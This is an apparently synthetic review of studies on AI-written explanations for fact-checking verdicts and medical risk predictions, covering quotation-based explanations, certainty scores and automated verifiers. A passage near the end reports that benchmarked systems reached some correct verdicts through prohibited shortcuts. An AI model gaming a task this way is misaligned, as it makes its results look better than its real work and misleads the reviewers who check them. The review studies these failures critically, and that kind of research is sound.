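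The experiment had a 3×2×2 design. Three groups of about 70 people saw different types of explanation. Everyone saw two claims for each combination of verdict (correct or incorrect) and certainty (high, meaning above 50%, or low), so half of the verdicts were wrong.

The control group's "explanation" only repeated the verdict and the certainty score. The two written explanations both quoted parts of the evidence:

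- A verdict explanation says how the quoted parts bear on whether the claim is true.
- An uncertainty explanation says how they raise or lower the model's certainty. It uses CLUE, the system from Sun's thesis.

One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The model correctly answered "false", with 31% certainty. The verdict explanation quoted a statement that a turbine on a good site could generate that much energy "in three years or less", and attributed the claim to a misrepresented quotation. A reader could easily follow this explanation.

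The uncertainty explanation was much stranger. The first document opens with a headline saying that, no, a professor didn't say a windmill will "never generate" the energy invested in it. The explanation quoted the headline as contradicting the claim, which raised certainty. Then it quoted a fragment of the same headline, without the "no", as agreeing with the claim, which lowered certainty. The fragment is quoted word for word but no longer means what the headline does.

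The certainty scores are hard to interpret as well. Warren and colleagues calculated uncertainty as entropy:

u = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Here P(y) is the probability the model gives to label y, which can be "true", "false" or "not enough information". Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one label and highest when it spreads it evenly. The paper doesn't explain how the entropy u was converted to a percentage. One common conversion is 1 − u/log 3. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this gives a certainty of 27%, although the model gives its verdict a probability of 70%. The instructions described the score as confidence that the verdict was correct, so a participant could easily have taken "31%" to mean that the model was probably wrong.

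### What people looked at

For each claim, participants chose either "Use AI prediction" or "Do more research", then ticked the sources of information they had based their decision on. They ticked the evidence for 67.8% of decisions, the explanation for 51.8%, the verdict for 41.1%, the certainty score for 31.0% and their own knowledge for 20.3%. The differences between sources were statistically significant (F(5, 1035) = 200.6, p < .001). Every group ticked the evidence most often, although in the group with uncertainty explanations the difference between evidence and explanation was not significant (p = .241).

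These are the main results by group, in per cent:

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who opened both documents for every claim | 55 | 57 | 83 |
| Decisions that used the evidence | 64.8 | 71.0 | 67.8 |
| Decisions that used the explanation | 59.5 | 61.4 | 34.4 |
| Correct verdicts followed | 71.4 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Incorrect verdicts followed | 32.1 | 39.5 | 35.5 |

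Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, people followed them between 10% and 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that participants opened the evidence more often because it appeared in the same window, so nobody had to leave the page. The task may also have helped, since the excerpts were short and the instructions pointed out the boxes that contained them.

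Both kinds of written explanation made people less likely to open everything, with the rate falling from 83% to 55% or 57% (p = .001 and p = .003). Written explanations that quote the evidence seem to have replaced some of the reading, which is much of their purpose, but whether that is safe depends on what they leave out.

People also followed the certainty score, using 62.6% of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of low-certainty ones. The score could not help them in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that half the verdicts at each certainty level were wrong.

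### Did the explanations increase overreliance?

Zhu and colleagues review several studies from 2021 to 2025 in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not it was right. Warren and colleagues did not find this effect. People followed about 36% of the incorrect verdicts, and the share did not differ significantly between the groups (F(2, 205) = 1.186, p = .307, reported in the final version of the paper, which Sun's thesis reprints). The groups were also about equally good at telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones, following the correct ones 37 to 39 percentage points more often.

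The difference was not significant, but a real one may still exist. The group with verdict explanations followed incorrect verdicts 4 percentage points more often than the control group. If every judgement were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from a decrease of about 4 points to an increase of about 12. An increase of 12 points would matter to anyone running a fact-checking service. An increase as large as the one Irons and colleagues found is unlikely, given the results of this experiment.

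People rated both kinds of written explanation as more helpful than the control (3.80 and 3.88 out of 5, against 3.32), but neither kind detectably improved their decisions.

People agreed with the model less often when they reported using the evidence (50% of decisions) than when they didn't (64%). The paper doesn't separate correct from incorrect verdicts here, so the difference could reflect better judgement or just more doubt. It is also unclear whether using the evidence lowered agreement, because someone who already suspects a verdict has more reason to look at the documents. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

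The trust scores are consistent with either interpretation. People who trusted the system more followed its verdicts more often (r = .43) and used the evidence less (r = −.29), but they rated their trust after the task, when they had seen how well the verdicts matched the documents.

### Why the two experiments disagree

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people with both passages and an explanation accepted about 57% of the wrong verdicts. In the later experiment, people with evidence and a written explanation accepted between 32% and 39%. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap, but the data can separate very few of them.

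The two studies used different control groups. Warren and colleagues' control group saw the model's verdict, so the experiment measures what an explanation adds to the verdict. In the earlier study, people who saw only the passages were given no verdict, so any harm from adding an explanation might have come from its argument or simply from the word "false" at its start. Much of the persuasive effect may come from the verdict alone, in which case the later experiment would find little extra effect from explanations even if they were no better than ChatGPT's.

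Warren and colleagues emphasise easy access to evidence as the cause, but everyone in their study had it, so there was no comparison group. Si and colleagues did have one, and found that access to passages reduced acceptance of wrong verdicts only from 65% to 57%, which could be chance. But their passages ran to ten paragraphs, while the later study by Warren and colleagues used two short excerpts. Evidence that takes a minute to read may protect people from wrong verdicts even if 1,900 words of it does not, but neither experiment tested this by varying the length.

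The explanations in the later study also quoted the document to show people where to look. That seems likely to help, since a reader can check a quoted phrase against the document much faster than a general summary. But no group had ordinary explanations without quotations, so the experiment can't show that the quotations made a difference. The earlier result is discouraging on this point, because ChatGPT's explanations in the combined group also pointed to the passages, though with citation numbers, which guide readers less precisely than quotations.

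Warren and colleagues also edited the explanations, giving them a uniform structure, matching their lengths, and adding information where the model had failed to follow its instructions. They describe these edits as minor, and several errors remained. One explanation misquotes a claim about "82% of gun owners" as "18%", and another changes "20-30% plastic" to "10-30%". The editing may still have removed confusing passages that would have affected people's decisions. No group saw the unedited versions, so the direction of any effect is unknown.

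The question participants were asked may matter most. Si and colleagues made people choose between true and false, so anyone who was unsure had to guess, and the explanation was the obvious basis for a guess. A "do more research" option lets unsure people avoid guessing. Someone who chose it every time would never follow a wrong verdict, but would also never decide whether a claim was true. Participants chose it for 27% of the correct verdicts.

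In a small pilot, Warren and colleagues first asked three people for true-or-false answers, with no time limit, and had them think aloud as they worked. The three concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the model, so the researchers changed the question and set a five-minute limit. This suggests that a true-or-false question doesn't always make people rely on the explanation, and may even lead them to ignore it when the evidence is short and they have plenty of time. But three people under observation are weak evidence, and the researchers changed the question and the time limit together, so their effects can't be separated.

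Finally, half of the verdicts in the later study were wrong, compared with 22% in the earlier one, and people who keep meeting errors may become more careful. To separate the effects of these differences, an experiment would have to show the same explanations with and without the documents, show the same documents with ordinary summaries, and ask everyone the same question. Results so far suggest only that when people have short evidence to hand and already know the verdict, an explanation that quotes the evidence doesn't do them much harm or measurably improve their decisions.

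### Evidence out of context

The explanations in the later study always agreed with the model's verdict, so when the verdict was wrong, the explanation made the evidence appear to support it. The clearest example is the claim "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics", which the model judged true. The verdict explanation quoted a document's statement that "the vast majority of brands on the shelves" have mesh tea bags made partly of plastic. In the document, that sentence comes immediately after the words "Yes, but not all tea bags."

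The omitted words refute the claim, so this is a real case of the selective quotation that the barbecue example illustrated. A reader who opened the document would have found the missing sentence next to the quoted one.

The uncertainty explanation for the same wrong verdict quoted the missing words, "not all tea bags", as a reason for lower certainty. It also mentioned a brand that uses no plastic, so a reader could have rejected the verdict without opening anything. CLUE looks for conflicts as well as agreement, so it is more likely to include evidence against its own answer. The group with uncertainty explanations followed the fewest incorrect verdicts, but the difference could be chance, and the paper doesn't give results for each claim. The format can also be confusing. One participant found the system helpful on some claims, but wrote that "in others I found it very contradictory and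 confused".

Sometimes an explanation quoted evidence that contradicted the model's answer. Another claim was that Cristiano Ronaldo was the only European football captain not to wear a rainbow armband at Euro 2020. The model answered "true" and, as support, quoted a sentence describing him as "among many other captains who wore normal armbands". The model misread the evidence but copied it correctly, so a careful reader could catch the mistake from the explanation alone.

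Some participants noticed mismatches like these. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Another trusted the system less when its decision contradicted the evidence, because that meant it had not properly considered what the documents said. Warren and colleagues conclude from these comments that people were relatively alert to evidence used out of context. But we can't tell from the comments how many people missed the sentence about tea bags, because anyone who missed it would have had nothing to comment on.

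People were less careful about where the evidence came from. Participants couldn't see the names of the sources and were asked to assume that the documents were reasonably reliable. Many complained about this, and some tried to judge reliability from the style of the text, often taking statistics as a good sign. The tea bag explanation says that a single bag releases 11.6 billion microplastics into a cup, a figure from a page by a company that sells plastic-free tea bags. Quoting such a figure word for word makes it easier to find in the document but doesn't make it more reliable.

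Warren and colleagues warn that explanations built on cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive, and that people may find them harder to detect when the documents are longer or more complex. In the final version of the paper, they add that more powerful models may write more persuasive misleading explanations than the one they tested. They also argue that access to the evidence reduces the danger, since readers can check whether a quotation is out of context. This helps only readers who open the document, and the written explanations led fewer people to open both documents.

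## Written reasoning tied to quotations in medical records

Reading the source is practical when it consists of two short excerpts, but medical records are much longer. In *EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026), the young children's records had a median length of 49,000 tokens by the age of 18 months. Few clinicians would read that much to check one prediction. The EviGen system writes its explanation in steps and attaches a quotation from the record to each step, so a reader gets the reasoning and its evidence together.

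They built versions to predict three outcomes: death within a year of leaving hospital in adults, and later diagnoses of autism and of ADHD in young children.

### How EviGen builds an explanation

1. EviGen cuts the patient's notes into passages of 200 tokens. It turns each passage and each diagnosis code into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It compares the passages and codes with 8 or 12 "queries", which are also lists of numbers. It switches on the queries that suit the patient, and each of these retrieves the four closest passages or codes.
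3. A small neural network combines what the queries retrieved into a probability.
4. A gradient method, Integrated Gradients, gives each passage a score for how far it raised or lowered the predicted risk.
5. A language model receives the probability and the top-scoring passages. For each passage it writes a summary, copies a quotation with a reference to the note, and explains how the quotation bears on the outcome. It then writes a short synthesis.
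6. A text search looks for each quotation in the note it cites.
7. A second language model, the verifier, checks each step and flags doubtful ones.

Nobody writes the queries in step 2. They start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. Each query q averages its retrieved passages x₁ to x₄, using the weights

αⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·xₖ)

where q·xⱼ measures how similar the query and the passage are. If the similarities were 2, 1, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. When more weight on a passage would improve the prediction, training moves the query towards that passage, and the query then retrieves similar passages from other patients' records. An ordinary search finds text about a topic someone has named, whereas these queries find whatever helped to predict the outcome.

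Like the systems that choose quotations before writing, EviGen selects its evidence first, but it also makes its prediction before the language model writes anything. The language model must then justify a probability it did not help produce. Its prompt requires each step to agree with the passage's score, so if a passage raised the predicted risk, the model must explain why it would.

The passages contribute to the prediction, whereas a quotation that a model supplies on request may not. However, each score applies to a whole passage and the language model quotes only part of it, so the quoted sentence may not be the part that affected the prediction.

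### Prediction and explanation quality

Li and colleagues measured predictive performance mainly by AUC, the chance that a system assigns a higher predicted risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| System | Death within a year | Autism | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best general-purpose model, no task training | 0.831 | 0.691 | 0.615 |
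| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on up to 32,000 tokens per record | 0.881 | 0.663 | 0.560 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on passages from a search | 0.864 | 0.689 | 0.647 |
| IRIS, an earlier system with the same queries for every patient | 0.868 | 0.703 | 0.669 |
| EviGen | 0.871 | 0.730 | 0.704 |

EviGen outperformed the general-purpose models partly because it had been trained on thousands of patients with known outcomes. Among the trained systems, it did best on the long childhood records but slightly worse than one fine-tuned model on the shorter hospital records. Its predictions are still far from reliable. For ADHD, it ranks the wrong child higher in about 30% of pairs, and the language model writes an equally orderly explanation whether the ranking is right or wrong.

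Li and colleagues applied 22 checks to each explanation. For each of the explanation's five steps, they checked that the cited note existed, that it contained the quotation, that the reasoning followed from the quotation, and that the step added no other facts. The other two checks covered the synthesis. Software checked that the notes existed and contained the quotations, and GPT-4o did the remaining checks.

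An explanation had to pass all 22 checks, a strict standard: if each check had an independent 98% chance of success, only 64% of explanations would pass. With GPT-4o-mini as the writer, 64.6% of EviGen's explanations for the mortality task passed, compared with 32.0% when the same model worked from passages found by an ordinary search and 23.1% when it worked from the full record. Across the three tasks and four writer models, EviGen's pass rate ranged from 26.7% to 68.3%. It beat both alternatives in 11 of 12 comparisons, once by only 0.6 percentage points.

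Li and colleagues call this pass rate faithfulness, but it measures only whether the quotations support the explanation. The text search is also too lenient for medicine. It accepts any quotation that is at least 90% similar to the source, so a 54-character quotation that changed a blood test result from 3.8 to 2.8 would score 98% and pass.

Seven medical students, not practising clinicians, compared three formats for the same 20 patients, and six preferred EviGen. Their average ratings were 3.49 out of 5 for EviGen, 3.34 for an ordinary written explanation and 2.71 for the selected passages alone, though they found the ordinary explanation easier to use. The students couldn't see the records and had to assume that the predictions were correct and the quotations genuine, so the study can't show whether EviGen helps anyone catch mistakes.

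### What the selected sentences leave out

A reader of EviGen's explanations sees only what the system selected. In *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a selection loses. Official confirmation of an overdose death in the United States can take months, but investigators usually write a report within days. The researchers, some of whom work for New York City's medical examiner, built a system that labels whether each report describes a suspected overdose.

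Experts defined 18 signs of an overdose, such as a history of cocaine use or a syringe at the scene. A small model selects every sentence that seems to show one of these signs and copies it word for word. A larger model, fine-tuned for the task, then predicts the label. Gupta and colleagues compared its accuracy on 927 test reports with different inputs (in per cent):

| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
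|---|---|---|
| Full report | 83.2 | 78.9 |
| Selected sentences | 79.8 | 78.6 |
| Full report and selected sentences | 84.7 | 84.9 |

Removing the full report and leaving only the selected sentences lowered the models' scores by 4.9 and 6.3 points, or about 45 and 58 reports, which roughly measures the value of the lost context. Gupta and colleagues write that the models did significantly worse with the sentences alone than with the report alone, but this fits only Llama's results, since the difference for Qwen was about three reports.

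Adding the selected sentences to the report raised Qwen's accuracy by 6 points, even though the report already contained them. Qwen apparently had trouble finding the evidence in the full report, as GPT-4 did with the abstract about gene expression. Llama gained only 1.5 points, which could be chance. For a model that struggles to find the evidence, quotations seem to work best alongside the full document, as pointers to the relevant passages.

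Much of the missing context is probably evidence against an overdose. All 18 signs concern drug use or drug-related items, so the system has no category for a sentence about chest pain or a fall. Someone who reads only the selected sentences gets a one-sided account unless those sentences happen to include contrary evidence.

Three cases in the paper show what a reviewer could do with the sentences:

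- In a correct "no", the system had recorded a history of drug use, but one sentence showed that the only known use was marijuana in the person's teens and twenties. The experts don't count marijuana as a sign. The quotation corrected a misleading category.
- In a wrong "no", the sentences mentioned a cut straw, a loose pill and powder that looked like crushed pills, but also the family's denial of drug use. A reviewer could overturn the label from these sentences alone.
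- In another wrong "no", the system selected only a statement that investigators found no illicit drugs and another that the family knew of no drug use. Both sentences support the wrong label.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that an expert could fix the third case by reviewing the sentences before the prediction. But there is no sign in those two sentences that anything is missing, so the expert would have to read the report.

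### From a blood test to a risk of death

Li and colleagues print one EviGen explanation in full. It gives a patient an 88% probability of dying within a year, and one of its five steps concerns the kidneys. The quotation gives the level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. The table follows this step from the record to the prediction:

| Link | Claim | How to check it |
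|---|---|---|
| Record to quotation | The note contains "Creatinine on admission was 3.8 from baseline 2.5-3.3" | Text search |
| Quotation to finding | Creatinine was above its usual level | Reading |
| Finding to diagnosis | The patient has stage IV chronic kidney disease | Medical knowledge and more of the record |
| Diagnosis to risk | Advanced kidney disease makes death more likely | Medical knowledge |
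| Passage to prediction | The passage raised the predicted risk, with a score of +0.1197 | Tests on the model |
| Prediction to label | The patient is at high risk | Outcomes of patients with similar predictions |

Any reader can see that "stage IV" isn't in the quotation. The stage may well be true, and the note may state it elsewhere, but doctors stage kidney disease by estimating how well the kidneys filter blood, which depends on more than one creatinine result. As with "a personal attack" in the barbecue case, the model has added an interpretation to a fact.

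Medical knowledge matters even more in the step about diabetes. According to the quotation, the hospital stopped the patient's usual diabetes treatment and gave insulin based on blood sugar readings. The model infers that the patient's diabetes may be poorly controlled. This inference is weak because hospitals often make this change routinely, but a reader without medical training would have little reason to doubt it.

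### A verifier trained on planted errors

EviGen's verifier is a version of Llama 3.1 8B. To train it, Li and colleagues took EviGen's explanations and had GPT-4o-mini insert errors, such as an invented symptom, an altered date or a citation to the wrong note. The verifier learned to tell the altered steps from the originals.

In the printed example, it passed 26 of 27 steps. It flagged "declining exercise tolerance" because the quotation for that step mentions only changes in weight. But it didn't flag "stage IV". It also passed a step about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, although the quotation mentions only a pacemaker and a blood thinner.

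The verifier may have found those details in the passages around the quotations, which it also appears to receive. If so, the quotations were too short to show the reader those details. The training data may also be a cause, because every step in EviGen's original explanations counted as correct. If the writer often adds details that its quotations don't support, the verifier has learned to accept them.

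The verifier's AUC was 0.978 on planted errors, but it did much less well on errors that arose naturally. For each of 300 patients, Li and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write ten explanations, ranked them by the verifier's score, and had GPT-4o judge whether the reasoning followed from the quotations. The lowest-ranked explanations passed 42.3% of the time, and the others 54.1%. Using the verifier to choose the best of the ten would have raised the pass rate only from 53% to 57%. The test included no human judgements, and Li and colleagues recommend the verifier only as a preliminary screen.

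### Letting a model check the explanation

General-purpose models can also serve as verifiers. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, tested this on 400 general knowledge questions that require several pieces of evidence. They gave a DeepSeek model the evidence, an answer and an explanation, and instructed it to judge whether the answer was supported and to check the explanation. They varied only the explanation, either rewording it harmlessly or corrupting it, for example by making Fiorello La Guardia mayor of Chicago instead of New York.

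Harmless rewording changed 1% to 4% of the verdicts, while corrupting the explanations changed 34% to 55%. So the model reacted to false statements, but it still marked 42% to 66% of the outputs with corrupted explanations as supported.

A human annotator then judged 50 items without seeing the model's verdicts. The model had accepted corrupted explanations in ten of them, and the annotator rejected nine of these or marked them unclear. The annotator also rejected 19 of 20 items that the model had rejected. Zhang and Wu chose the items to include many revealing cases, so nine in ten is not a general error rate.

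Some of the wrong acceptances probably came from asking the model for a single verdict on both the answer and the explanation. Zhang and Wu asked for separate verdicts on 100 of the questions, using explanations in which a name or other detail had been swapped. The model judged 90% of the answers supported, but only 12% of the explanations faithful to the evidence.

The effect also varied by verifier. Corrupting the explanation changed 75% to 77% of the verdicts from a Qwen model, 28% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5, and only 2% to 8% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning model. The DeepSeek model seems to have worked from the evidence and mostly ignored the explanation, which is a sensible way to check an answer but doesn't protect against a false explanation. This variation is a good reason to test any verifier with planted errors before using it, although the questions weren't medical.

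Researchers can also build an automatic check into training. Shin and Kim (2026), in *GLoC-EHR*, trained a model to list findings from a patient's record before predicting an outcome, and rewarded it for the list:

reward = 2S − 1, where S = (credit for all findings) / max(m, 4)

Here m is the number of findings listed. A finding that isn't in the record, or that repeats an earlier one, gets no credit. Any other clinical finding gets 1 minus the share of training records that contain it, so a routine blood test gets little credit. Suppose the model lists three findings that occur in 10%, 30% and 90% of training records, and a fourth that it invented. The credits are 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0, so S is 0.425 and the reward is −0.15.

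The reward doesn't cover the reasoning that follows the list, so a model could earn it by listing true findings and then draw a bad inference from them. When Shin and Kim gave their model direct access to individual events in the record, it cited different findings, but this had no detectable effect on its answers.

An automatic check can also cover how a model gathered its evidence. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 systems investigate 750 questions about patient records and cite evidence for their verdicts. Each system got between 65.3% and 76.1% of its verdicts right. Excluding correct verdicts reached through a prohibited shortcut lowered accuracy by 4.8 to 14.8 points. In the worst case, about one in five correct verdicts involved such a shortcut, which a reviewer checking only the verdicts would have missed.

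### What the extra steps cost

EviGen needs a separate selector for each outcome, and training one takes thousands of patients whose outcomes are known. The training runs in under 30 minutes on a single graphics processor, whereas fine-tuning Llama on long records took 35 to 80 processor-hours on faster hardware. The verifier needs far more data. Li and colleagues used three explanations for each of 1,800 patients and made 30 corrupted versions of each, for a total of 167,400 training examples. Every new prediction then requires selection, scoring, writing, a text search and verification.

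The overdose system also needed labelled sentences. None existed, so Gupta and colleagues used the majority vote of three larger models as labels, although the models agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.36). Corrections from experts raised the sentence selector's F1 from 0.60 to 0.68. Of the 204 corrections, 111 were for sentences it shouldn't have selected and 70 were for evidence it had missed, often because the report used a drug's street name.

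In the overdose system, an expert can correct the selected sentences before the larger model uses them, so a correction can change the label, but correcting EviGen's written explanation does not change its prediction.

In both systems, errors in selection affect everything that follows. Suppose EviGen's selector misses a note about a cancer diagnosis. The language model can't quote the note, the text search confirms the quotations the model does use, and the verifier finds that each step agrees with the selected passages. The explanation could pass all 22 checks without mentioning the cancer.
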